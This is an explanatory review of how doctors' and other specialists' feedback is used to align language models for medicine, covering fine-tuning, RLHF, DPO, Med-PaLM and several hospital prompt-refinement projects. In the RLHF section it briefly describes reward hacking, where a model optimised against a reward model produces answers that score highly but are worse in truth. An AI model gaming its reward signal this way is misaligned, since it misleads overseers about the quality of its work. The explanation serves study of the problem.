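# Expert Feedback in Aligning Language Models for Medicine and Other High-Stakes Fields: Methods and Evidence

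## What expert feedback is and how it differs from conventional fine-tuning

Expert feedback is a correction, grade, preference, criterion or piece of reasoning from a qualified specialist that developers use to change a language model's outputs. The specialists are mostly doctors, but social workers, lawyers and scientists do similar work in other fields where a wrong answer can have serious consequences. Some methods use the feedback to retrain the model, while others change only the text given to it.

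Expert feedback is one form of human-in-the-loop design, in which people respond to a system's outputs and their responses change its later behaviour. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis, 2026), a review of 134 studies, uses the term more widely, for any design in which human input has a practical effect on how people develop, deploy, supervise or govern an AI system. It classes learning from human feedback as one training method within that definition. The narrower sense excludes much of this. For example, a radiologist who signs off each machine-written report without affecting the next one is supervising the system but not giving feedback.

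### Language models, weights and prompts

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write an answer, the program draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product is tiny for anything longer than a phrase, so researchers work with its logarithm, the log-probability, which is negative and rises towards zero as the answer becomes more likely.

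The model calculates these probabilities using adjustable numbers called weights. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion, according to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025). In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

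Pretraining produces a model that continues documents rather than one that answers questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers in two sentences and stops. Lambert calls the training that follows pretraining "post-training", which includes the uses of expert feedback that change a model's weights.

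A prompt is the text a model receives when it is used, such as instructions, examples, and the details of a case. Changing the prompt changes the output but not the model's weights. Zero-shot prompting gives an instruction without examples. Few-shot prompting adds a few questions with their answers, and chain-of-thought prompting includes the intermediate reasoning in those examples so that the model writes out its own reasoning before it answers. With self-consistency, developers sample several of these reasoning chains and take the most common final answer. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) finds relevant documents, such as clinical guidelines, and adds them to the prompt.

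### Where an expert can act

Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Healthcare Stakeholders*, group the ways health professionals can contribute by stage of a model's development and use. Professionals can label and check pretraining data, write instructions for an intermediate round of training, give feedback on outputs after that round, and write prompts once the model is in use. Grouping the contributions by the expert's task gives a slightly different list.

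| What the expert does | What the developers get | What happens to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Defines the task | A specification: the written definition of what the system should produce and what counts as correct | Nothing directly |
| Edits the prompt | Better instructions or better examples | Nothing |
| Supplies reasoning at the time of use | Text about the case in hand, which goes into the prompt | Nothing |
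| Grades answers | Marks or scores | They change if the grades go on to train the model |
| Chooses between answers | Preference data: records of which of two answers a rater judged better | They usually change |
| Writes criteria | A rubric: a list of explicit criteria, often weighted, for scoring an answer | They change if the rubric's score serves as a training signal |

Most accounts of these methods start from a task that somebody has already defined, so the work of defining it is easy to overlook. In *When the Domain Expert Has No Time*, Kothari, Vossler and colleagues set out to build a tool to summarise patients' social needs for social workers at a San Francisco public hospital. They found that the critical difficulty was specifying which information the summary should contain, more than wording the prompt.

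When there are far more answers than a specialist could read, developers use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares other models' answers. Experts set the standard by writing the rubric or by grading a sample of answers that developers use to check the judge. The answers are often responses to vignettes, short written clinical cases used to test a model or a clinician.

### Conventional fine-tuning

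Conventional fine-tuning is further training of a model to reproduce a fixed set of example texts or answers. Its other name is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Somebody assembles prompts, each with a reference answer, and training lowers the following quantity, the loss, over the whole collection:

loss = −(log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(last token))

Each p is the probability the model assigns to one token of the reference answer, given the prompt and the reference tokens before it. Suppose the reference answer contains "call an ambulance" and the model assigns "ambulance" a probability of 0.5 after "call an". That token adds 0.693 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the token adds only 0.105.

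Supervised fine-tuning is cheap and stable, and every token supplies a signal, but that signal only reflects how closely the model's output matches the reference text. A tenfold dosing error may sit in a single token out of two hundred, and the loss gives that token no more weight than a comma. Training also differs from use because the model always continues from a correct reference text in training, whereas in use it continues from its own output, including any mistakes. Srivastava and Aggarwal write that supervised training can teach factual reliability or safety if the examples represent those qualities well enough, but it does not optimise them directly.

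Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give another reason why imitation falls short in *Direct Preference Optimization*. A model should know about a misconception that half the population holds, but it should not assert it in half its answers on the subject. Human text contains both knowledge and errors, so a method that imitates it depends on someone removing the errors first.

Developers can also fine-tune a model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. This uses fewer computing resources than training all the weights, and the training objective can stay the same.

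### What expert feedback does differently

Expert feedback responds to the model's own outputs, whereas conventional fine-tuning uses reference answers written beforehand. The writer of a reference answer has to guess where the model will go wrong, but a doctor who reads the model's answer to a case can see its mistake. Feedback can also be negative. According to Lambert, fine-tuning on instructions updates the model token by token towards a specific text, while learning from preferences works on whole responses and shows the model which kinds of response to avoid.

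Expert feedback tends to be collected in rounds, because the model's outputs change once it has been trained on the feedback. The template is InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 adaptation of GPT-3, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Raters compared answers, the developers trained on the comparisons, and the improved model could then produce new answers for the raters to compare. Repeating the process helps because a scoring system trained on judgements of one model's answers is accurate only for roughly similar answers, so the old judgements become less useful as the model's answers change. In practice, the InstructGPT team collected most of its comparisons from the early models and only some from the later ones.

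An expert can also give feedback by judging answers, whereas conventional fine-tuning needs a complete example answer. Saying which of two discharge letters is better takes less time than writing a good one, and Rafailov and colleagues note that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. But a choice between two letters doesn't show whether the rater objected to the dose, the tone or the length. Written corrections and rubrics are used partly to recover that information.

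Finally, feedback can be used to correct a prompt, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Kothari and colleagues could not fine-tune a model because the social workers prepared their summaries in their heads, so there were no reference texts to imitate. Most software for improving prompts automatically also needs labelled examples. But the social workers could review outputs and object to them in one-hour meetings every few weeks. Anyone can read a correction to a prompt, and it is much easier to inspect or withdraw than a correction to several billion weights.

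### Where the line blurs

Most projects combine conventional fine-tuning with feedback. For InstructGPT, a team of 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate them before using human comparisons of answers. The supervised stage used about 13,000 prompts, the comparison stage 33,000, and the final stage 31,000 with no human labels. Almost every later system that learns from preferences has had a supervised stage or was built on a model that had one, because raters can't usefully compare answers from a model that doesn't yet produce sensible ones.

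Rejection sampling combines conventional fine-tuning and feedback in a different way. Developers generate several answers to each prompt, keep only those that a grader scores well, and fine-tune the model on them. The loss is the ordinary supervised one, but the model wrote the training texts and a grader's judgement selected them. Preference training, by contrast, can rely on ratings of text that the model being trained did not write, because practitioners like to reuse public preference datasets, as Rafailov and colleagues point out.

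In medicine, expert feedback and conventional fine-tuning overlap most often when experts write example answers. Supervised training on those answers is conventional, whatever the writer's expertise. But if the experts wrote them after reading the model's failures and will also read the next version's output, the conventional training step is part of a feedback loop. A workable test for expert feedback is whether a specialist's reaction to the system's output changes what the system does next. The choice of loss function has little bearing on whether a method meets that test.

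### From preferences to scores

To train on choices, developers need to turn them into numbers. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that each answer has a hidden score s and that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead gives 0.73, and a two-point lead gives 0.88. Adding ten points to both scores does not change the probability.

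A reward model learns such scores from human judgements. Developers usually take a language model that has been through supervised fine-tuning, replace its final step with one that outputs a single number, and train it to lower −log σ(s(preferred) − s(rejected)) over all the recorded choices. The loss on a pair is 0.313 if the preferred answer leads by one point and 1.313 if it trails by one point. Training lowers the loss by raising the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected one's.

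The assumption of one hidden score matters a great deal when the raters are experts, because it can hide their disagreement. If half of a panel of cardiologists firmly prefers answer A and the other half firmly prefers B, the best-fitting difference in scores is zero, the same as for a panel that finds the two answers equally good. A 70–30 split gives the majority's answer a lead of 0.85, but the scores don't record the minority's reasons. Srivastava and Aggarwal say that disagreement among raters limits how accurate any reward model can become.

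With a reward model in hand, developers can apply reinforcement learning: the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The full sequence of supervised fine-tuning, reward model and reinforcement learning is what people normally mean by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The quantity to maximise is

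average score − β × (divergence from the reference model)

The reference model is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the copy's, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates the judgments of the people it learned from. A language model strongly optimized for the reward model's score can produce answers that score highly but that a person would not rate highly, a failure known as reward hacking. Srivastava and Aggarwal cite experiments by Gao and colleagues in which the reward model's score kept rising after the true quality had levelled off or begun to fall.

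The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), typically keeps four models in memory: the model being trained, the reference copy, the reward model and a critic that estimates the expected score. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the critic and credits each answer by how far its score is above or below the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. The score can also come from sources other than a reward model, such as a checking program in mathematics or programming, and developers have tried rubrics as rewards in medicine.

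Raters in the study by Ouyang and colleagues preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time. The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt, so prompting alone could provide some of the advantage. On tasks where every fact should come from the supplied text, InstructGPT models invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The researchers also wrote that the procedure aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mainly their contractors and themselves. Expert feedback changes who is in that group, but the group is still small.

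### Training directly on preferences

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains directly on preference data and needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It rests on a piece of algebra. For any scoring function, the model that best trades score against divergence is already known in closed form: it multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(score/β) and rescales so that everything adds up to one. Turned round, the same equation expresses the score through the two models' probabilities:

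score = β × (log p(answer) − log p₀(answer)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Here p is the probability under the model in training and p₀ the probability under the reference model. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores for the same prompt, so the last term cancels. What remains is the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β × (Δ(chosen) − Δ(rejected))), where Δ(answer) = log p(answer) − log p₀(answer)

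Before training, the model and its reference copy are identical, so both Δs are zero and the DPO loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Suppose training then raises the chosen answer's log-probability by 2 relative to the reference model and lowers the rejected answer's by 3. The chosen answer is now about seven times as likely as before and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, σ(0.5) is 0.622, and the loss falls to about 0.474. The pair also changes the weights less, because DPO scales each update by how wrong the current ordering is, and that factor has fallen from 0.5 to 0.378.

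The loss depends only on the gap between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities. If the chosen answer's log-probability had dropped by 1 and the rejected answer's by 6, the margin would still be 0.5 and the loss would be the same, even though the doctor's preferred answer would have become less likely. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answer can lower its loss only by making that answer more likely. Some developers therefore run supervised fine-tuning first and then use preferences to refine the result.

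In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did as well as PPO or better at controlling the sentiment of a text, summarising and single-turn conversation. DPO is also far simpler to run, which makes it attractive to a hospital group with a few thousand comparisons and a modest computing budget. Srivastava and Aggarwal report that DPO tends to favour long answers and can overfit to wrong labels because its implied score is unbounded. Such overfitting would show on a small expert data set in which several choices are slips or matters of taste.

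### Measuring agreement between experts

If experts are to supply the standard, it matters whether they share one. Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which different raters give the same judgement. The raw percentage misleads when one verdict is much commoner than the other, since two raters who call nearly everything safe will agree most of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

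κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce.

Two doctors can agree on most answers and still have a low kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. For example, they might each judge the same 100 answers, each call 80 of them safe, and agree on 80 answers in all. By chance alone, both would say "safe" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of answers and both "unsafe" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so the expected agreement is 68%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.375. It is low because the doctors often disagree about which answers are unsafe, and those judgements matter most for a model meant to avoid unsafe answers. They agree on 70 safe answers and 10 unsafe ones and split on the other 20, so each doctor confirms only half of the 20 answers the other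 flagged as unsafe.

The same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.6 if each doctor had called half the answers safe. This makes kappas hard to compare between data sets with very different proportions of bad answers. A kappa is easiest to interpret when reported with the raw percentage agreement.

### Med-PaLM

The best-known early attempt to adapt a large language model with clinicians' help was Google's Med-PaLM. *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi et al., Nature, July 2023; preprint 2022) describes how it was built from Flan-PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that had already undergone conventional fine-tuning on general instructions. Four clinicians helped choose examples and write few-shot prompts for Flan-PaLM. The model correctly answered 67.6% of MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, beating the previous best by more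 than 17 percentage points. Chain-of-thought examples alone did not improve accuracy, but taking a vote among the answers from 11 sampled chains did.

The model's results on multiple-choice questions made it look better than it was. Clinicians read its free-text answers to questions like those patients type into a search engine, and judged only 61.9% of the answers to be in line with scientific consensus.

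The remedy was a variant of prompt tuning, which trains a soft prompt while the model's own weights stay frozen. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers before processing it. A soft prompt is a block of such numbers used without any words, and training adjusts them from random starting values. In Med-PaLM, the soft prompt came before an ordinary written prompt with instructions and examples, and the researchers called the combination instruction prompt tuning. They preferred it to fine-tuning the full model because computing and clinicians' time are expensive.

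Five clinicians in the US and the UK wrote answers to a random sample of consumer health questions. They then discarded the question-answer pairs they thought unsuitable as examples, usually because they could not write an ideal answer, for instance when the necessary information was unknown. That left only 65 training examples. The filter probably also removed the cases that would have shown the model how to handle a question without a good answer.

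For the test, a panel of clinicians wrote reference answers to 140 more questions, and a different panel of nine rated all the answers without knowing which came from a person. Five people without medical training judged how helpful the answers were.

| Share of answers that raters judged to | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| agree with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
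| show correct recall of medical knowledge | 76.3% | 95.4% | 97.8% |
| be potentially harmful | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| omit important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| contain inappropriate or incorrect content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
| be helpful (lay raters) | 60.6% | 80.3% | 91.1% |

Most rows show a large gain from 65 examples. However, the share of answers with incorrect content rose from 16.1% to 18.7%, a difference of three or four answers out of 140 that could be chance. The gap between the tuned model and the clinicians, about 26 such answers against two, could not be chance. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the tuning taught the model to write in more detail, so it left out less but had more room for error. If so, the clinicians' examples mainly changed how much of its existing knowledge the model included in its answers. That would fit what Lambert calls the elicitation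 theory of post-training, in which training draws out abilities the pretrained model already has. Lambert expects the theory to hold eventually only for lighter training, such as the kind that specialises a model, and tuning on 65 examples is very light.

Only one clinician rated each answer, so the study could not measure how far clinicians agreed on these questions. That is a serious gap for a judgement like "potentially harmful", and the researchers note that physicians often differ substantially about how severe a harm is.

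Med-PaLM is a borderline case. It was trained to imitate fixed example texts, as in conventional fine-tuning, but its weights did not change, as in prompting. Clinicians' grades revealed Flan-PaLM's failings and prompted this extra training, but were not used in it. The method for its successor, Med-PaLM 2, was closer to conventional fine-tuning. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that Google instruction fine-tuned the underlying model on the training portions of the medical question sets. Ding and colleagues report that Med-PaLM 2's score on MedQA reached 86.5%. Because Google had also switched to a stronger underlying model, PaLM 2, the improvement is weak evidence about which way of using the clinicians' work was better.

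## Hospital staff define the task and correct the prompt

The clinicians who worked on Med-PaLM wrote answers to questions in a format everyone already understood. Hospital teams that build their own tools often start with a task nobody has written down and experts who have almost no time to describe it. Four systems published between 2024 and 2026 address that problem by changing prompts and specifications, without changing the language model's weights.

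### A summary that existed only in people's heads

The fullest account comes from Zuckerberg San Francisco General, a safety-net hospital, which treats patients whether or not they can pay. Its 23 inpatient social workers arrange safe discharges and help patients with problems such as homelessness, hunger and addiction. Before meeting a patient, a social worker reads notes from earlier emergency visits, psychiatric consultations and hospital stays to find out what the patient is likely to need. The team spends more than 300 hours a week on this reading, about 13 hours per person, and more patients need help than it can handle. The hospital asked data scientists from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) to build a tool to summarise these notes.

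The project had only an hour of the social workers' time every few weeks. Kothari and colleagues call this a catch-22, because the places that could gain the most from such a tool have the least time for the meetings needed to build it.

The lack of written summaries ruled out automatic prompt optimisation as well as fine-tuning. In prompt optimisation, a program that usually includes a language model writes candidate prompts, runs each one on examples with known answers, and keeps or revises whichever scores best. DSPy and TextGrad are two well-known tools of this kind. Some newer methods replace the known answers with criticism of each output from several LLM judges. The UCSF team saw little use in these either, because such criticism seldom clarifies what a particular field requires. For example, a judge can check whether a summary mentions housing but can't determine which housing details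 this hospital's social workers act on.

Four conventional approaches also failed. Data scientists shadowed the social workers and then wrote a prompt themselves, but they still didn't understand the practical needs of the job. They tried using old social work notes as reference summaries, but those notes record conversations with patients, not the contents of the chart. They asked the social workers for general requirements and turned these into a prompt for the social workers to adjust. The requirements were too vague to translate, and the social workers had no time to keep correcting a long summary. Finally, the team asked the social workers to annotate notes for testing, but they had time for a few at most.

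### Fifteen attributes and three tiers of people

Two changes allowed the project to progress. The team recruited clinicians and clinical researchers with some exposure to data science as intermediaries. They had more time than the social workers and knew more about hospital work than the data scientists. The team also replaced the free-form summary with 15 attributes, such as housing, food insecurity, medical equipment and the patient's contacts, drawn from a federal screening questionnaire and the social workers' daily needs. People can debate and correct the definition of one attribute without changing the other 14. The model must also support each item with an exact quotation, so a social worker can check it against the original note.

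The definitions then went through three tiers, each using people with less time to spare. In the first, the data scientists used the hospital's onboarding documents for new social workers, which explained local services and vocabulary, and old social work notes, which supplied example phrases. No single onboarding document covered every need, and some were out of date. The data scientists got better results by having a language model rewrite the definitions from the onboarding documents than by translating them by hand.

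In the second tier, the intermediaries annotated a small set of notes using the same instructions as the model. When they disagreed with each other or with the model, the cause was often the wording of the instructions, which they revised with the data scientists. Only the questions they could not resolve this way went to the social workers, who reviewed the definitions and annotated the notes that the intermediaries could not.

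The mental health attribute went through four versions. The last column shows the share of the model's extractions that an LLM judge accepted as correct.

| Version | What the prompt said about mental health | Source of the change | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The name of the category and nothing else | Data scientists | 80% |
| 2 | Added local facilities and legal measures to look for, such as psychiatric holds | Onboarding documents | 88% |
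| 3 | Added a definition: depression, anxiety, suicidal thoughts, or psychiatric symptoms that affect functioning | Intermediaries | 93% |
| 4 | Added examples that count, such as hallucinations, and examples that don't | Old social work notes | 95% |

The examples of what doesn't count are perhaps the most useful addition. One is a note saying that staff sent a resident to the emergency room, which is excluded because the reason may have been physical. Another is a resident saying she still felt scared. A data scientist would have had trouble inventing either example, and a model using the first version of the prompt could easily have counted both by mistake.

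The shortage of expert time also changed one of the tool's attributes. An early draft had an attribute for interpersonal violence. Recognising it took professional judgement that neither the intermediaries nor the data scientists had, so they could not have checked the model's output. The team widened the attribute to "safety", which covers abuse and assault but also repeated falls, unexplained injuries and self-neglect. Kothari and colleagues present this as a way of reducing risk, and it did allow non-specialists to check the attribute. But a social worker who wants to know about violence at home now gets a broader category.

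### How well the summary tool did

The team ran the LLM judge on 1,216 notes from 99 patients after each revision. Average acceptance rose from 77% to 88% with the onboarding documents, to 91% with the intermediaries' feedback and to 95% with the examples from old notes. More than half of the gain came from the onboarding documents, which the hospital had written for another purpose. Later revisions had less room to improve the score, so the smaller gain from the intermediaries' feedback doesn't mean it was unimportant. None of the four versions isolates the social workers' own contribution.

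The researchers used the judge to roughly measure how clear a prompt was. A clear prompt can still specify the wrong task, so people also had to check the output. Four intermediaries and data scientists annotated 85 notes after three training sessions. To make sure the sample included rarer needs, the team had a language model estimate how likely each note was to mention each attribute, and gave likelier notes a higher chance of selection.

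| Attribute | Judge, first prompt | Judge, final prompt | Tool agrees with annotators | Annotators agree with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food insecurity | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Housing | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Mental health | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Outpatient therapy | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Patient contacts | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Reason for consultation | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
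| All attributes | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Overall, the tool agreed with the annotators as often as they agreed with each other. Raw agreement overstates how reliable these judgments are, because most notes don't mention most needs. In the appendix, Kothari and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.60 between the tool and the annotators and 0.62 between annotators. By this measure, the tool still agrees with the annotators about as well as they agree with each other, but their own agreement is weaker than the raw figure of 0.89 suggests.

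The judge failed to flag the two attributes that the tool extracted least accurately, patient contacts and the reason for consultation. It accepted 99% of the patient contact extractions, but the annotators agreed with only 72% of them. The gap was just as wide for the other attribute.

For mental health, the annotators agreed with each other only 63% of the time, even after four versions of the definition and three training sessions. That figure comes from only eight or nine notes, the tenth that more than one person annotated, so it could be due to chance. If it isn't, the definition still left a lot to the annotators' judgment.

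None of the annotators was a social worker. Their agreement with the tool shows that it follows the written definitions, but the support for the definitions themselves comes from the social workers' reviews during the project. The social workers thought the prototype "very likely" to speed up their work. Kothari and colleagues report no survey or timing study to support that judgment, and they don't report how many hours the social workers contributed in total. They had yet to test the tool in daily use.

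### Choosing which notes an expert should correct

When an expert can correct only a few dozen notes, the choice of notes matters. The social work team sent experts whatever had confused the intermediaries. Karayanni, Awwad and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping Experts in the Loop*, instead chose notes based on the model's uncertainty. Their system, StructEase, sorts clinical notes into categories and rewrites its prompt after each batch of expert labels.

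Each round begins with a random tenth of the notes that the expert hasn't yet labelled. The model classifies them with the current prompt, and the system calculates its confidence in each answer from the probabilities of the tokens in that answer:

confidence = exp((log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n)

The model's confidence in an answer is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. For example, an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 gets a confidence of 0.71. The expert then labels the ten notes with the lowest confidence in each category. Sampling by category keeps common categories from crowding out rare ones. Notes that the expert and the model label differently become examples in the next prompt, which a language model writes.

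The test task was to classify emergency department notes about people injured on scooters, bicycles and similar vehicles as "helmet", "no helmet" or "unclear". Two physicians labelled 2,000 notes and resolved every disagreement by discussion. The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, averaged over the three categories. F1 combines precision (the share of notes put in a category that belong there) with recall (the share of notes belonging in a category that the model found). They ran the system six times with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The average score rose from 0.935 with the first prompt to 0.973 after one round of 30 labels and 0.986 after two. The "no helmet" category improved most, from 0.88 to 0.98.

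Choosing the notes by low confidence also beat choosing them at random. After one round, the median scores were 0.974 and 0.959, a difference that only just reached statistical significance (P = 0.044). But if the model is confident and wrong about some type of note, the expert will seldom see that type.

### Revising the specification along with the prompt

Zuckerberg San Francisco General also wanted to know why some patients stay longer than they should and why others come back within 30 days. These questions have less definite answers than whether somebody wore a helmet, and hospitals usually investigate them with chart reviews, interviews and workshops. The San Francisco hospital's earlier analyses used Lean, a method from manufacturing, and each took about 100 person-hours for 25 patients.

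In *AI-Assisted Hypothesis Generation for Hospital Quality Improvement*, Vossler, Feng and colleagues (2026) could revise the whole specification, including the prompt, the aim of the analysis, the patients it covered, the notes the model read, the definition of a correct answer and the way people checked the results. One data scientist wrote the prompts, and six reviewers, including physicians, nurses and quality improvement leaders, gave feedback.

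In the study of long stays, the team saved expert time by having the data scientist review the first three rounds alone, checking two patients in the first, five in the second and ten in the third. A clinician joined in the fourth round, and the full group took part only in the last two. The clinician soon noticed that the model was attributing long stays to severe illness, which the hospital can't control. Later prompts also excluded other factors, such as full nursing homes and insurance refusals, and required the model to argue both for and against each factor it proposed.

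The aim was the hardest part of the prompt to get right. In early versions, the model had to identify factors that had lengthened a stay by at least 12 hours. In the sixth, a factor counted only if it would still add six hours or more after the hospital had fixed every other problem on the list. The model reasoned more systematically with this definition, working out how one delay might mask another, but the definition did not match how the clinicians were rating. After repeated discussions, the team realised that the clinicians had been judging each delay by itself, whatever its effect on the date of discharge. With the final prompt, the model judges whether fixing a gap would "streamline patient flow". This instruction is vaguer than the one it replaced, but it describes what the experts were doing.

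The team behind the readmission study had planned to cover all unplanned readmissions but narrowed the analysis to four groups of diagnoses, partly because the reviewers didn't know enough about rarer diseases to check the output. The limits of the available reviewers had also limited the social work project's tool on interpersonal violence.

In the final test, the reviewers rated each factor from 1 to 5 for patients the team had held back, and the researchers compared these ratings with the model's.

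| | Long stays | Readmissions |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays reviewed | 52 | 44 |
| Expert ratings | 287 | 290 |
| Model within one point of the expert | 76.7% | 71.0% |
| Model exactly the same as the expert | 32.1% | 28.3% |
| Two experts within one point of each other | 72.6% | 72.5% |
| Two experts exactly the same | 31.5% | 23.0% |

The rows comparing two experts cover only the 18 and 20 factors that every reviewer rated. Agreement within one point is easy to reach on a five-point scale. Two raters choosing at random would agree within one point 52% of the time and exactly 20% of the time. The model does better than chance, but the experts matched each other exactly on only 23% of readmission ratings, so their ratings are a weak standard for the model to match.

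The reviewers also saw the model's reasoning before giving a rating, and they didn't read the charts independently. Vossler and colleagues acknowledge that this may have pulled the ratings towards the model's. It also means the test can't show which causes the model missed. Reviewers could have reported missing causes in a comment box, but none had time to.

The time savings are easier to accept. Expert review took under five hours per study during the revisions and another 10 to 12 person-hours for the final test, not counting the work of building the system. The system then analysed 500 hospital stays in about half an hour. It found all six types of delay from the manual analysis and six themes that analysis had not listed, including late conversations about the goals of care. Every cause on the list is still a hypothesis, and the hospital has not yet shown that fixing any of them shortens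 a stay.

### Clinicians check what goes into a risk score

With risk scores, unlike in the other hospital projects, the outcome is on record, so anyone can measure how well a score predicts it. *Human-AI co-design for clinical prediction models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) uses risk scores to study what clinicians contribute when a program can already optimise scores by itself. The system, HACHI, builds scores from a few yes/no questions about a patient's notes, such as whether the patient lost consciousness.

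An AI agent pulls key phrases from every note, finds those most associated with the outcome, and turns them into candidate questions. A language model answers each candidate question for every patient, and the agent fits a simple statistical model to the answers. A new question replaces an old one if it improves prediction on held-out patients. When the search ends, clinicians and data scientists review the chosen questions, their weights, and the patients for whom the score was wrong. They then change the agent's instructions, the data, or the search procedure and run the search again.

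The first score predicts which children with a head injury have a traumatic brain injury. Doctors want to find these children without sending every child for a CT scan, because the radiation can cause cancer. The researchers selected 400 children with a brain injury and 400 without from two campuses of a children's hospital, and asked for five questions. They report the AUC, the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect score gives an AUC of 1.

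| Round | What the team changed | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: default instructions | 0.92, falling to 0.88 on corrected data |
| 2 | Removed children whose diagnosis was already known; required questions about the patient, not the note | 0.90 |
| 3 | Required each question's weight to point in the clinically expected direction | 0.90 |
| 4 | Gave the two campuses equal weight | 0.91 |

The first result looked excellent but was partly misleading. One question asked about a brain bleed, which doctors usually discover from the CT scan that the score is supposed to help them decide whether to order. Many of the children had arrived from another emergency department with a diagnosis or a scan, and for others, notes dated before the scan included its results. Another question asked whether the note mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, but a mention reflects what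 a doctor chose to write down more than the child's condition.

In the second round, a normal result on the coma scale appeared to raise the risk of brain injury. This makes no clinical sense, and it led to the rule about weights. The third-round score had an AUC of 0.93 at the Oakland campus but only 0.71 at Mission Bay, which supplied a quarter of the patients and sees a broader mix of children. Equal weighting raised the AUC at Mission Bay to 0.86 and left Oakland's unchanged.

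PECARN, the rule most widely used for these decisions, had an AUC of 0.75 on the same notes. When the two caught a similar share of injuries, HACHI's final score cleared 81% of uninjured children, compared with 56% for PECARN. HACHI had the advantage of learning from this hospital's notes. The researchers also had to reconstruct PECARN's inputs from text, whereas a doctor would normally supply them at the bedside.

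The second score uses ten questions to predict acute kidney injury after general surgery. The data covered 800 patients who developed it and 800 who didn't. The AUC was 0.60 in the first round. The team pointed out that the instructions covered only the patient's characteristics, although the type of operation often matters more. The AUC rose to 0.70 when surgical factors were included, and to 0.73 after a third round with more precise questions. The AUCs for the three rounds were 0.61, 0.77 and 0.76 on patients from a later period.

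Part of that improvement came from fixing an omission in the agent's original instructions, and the final score is still weak. When the agent is set to catch 92% of kidney injuries, it correctly clears only 31% of the patients who will not develop one.

The teams spent one or two hours per round reviewing results. UCSF's *How New AI Framework Can Help Doctors Build Better Tools* (2026) reports a total of under eight hours for a process that often takes months.

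### Do experts add anything that an optimiser lacks?

Karayanni and colleagues conclude that keeping an expert in the loop outperforms full automation, but their comparison on the helmet task supports that claim less than it first appears to.

| Method | Expert labels used | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a person | None | 0.735 |
| DSPy without labels | None | 0.962 |
| StructEase, one round | 30, chosen by low confidence | 0.973 |
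| DSPy with labels | 30, chosen at random | 0.980 |
| StructEase, two rounds | 60, chosen by low confidence | 0.986 |

With 30 labels each, the automatic tool, DSPy, did slightly better than StructEase. StructEase scored higher only with 60 labels, and the 95% confidence interval for that score, 0.972 to 0.997, includes DSPy's 0.980. The better version of DSPy also used expert labels, so the experiment compares two ways of using an expert and doesn't show what happens without one. In StructEase's favour, it changed only the prompt, whereas the researchers describe the labelled version of DSPy as also fine-tuning the model. The prompt written by a person came last by a wide margin. On a well-defined question, experts seem to be useful for labelling but not for writing prompts.

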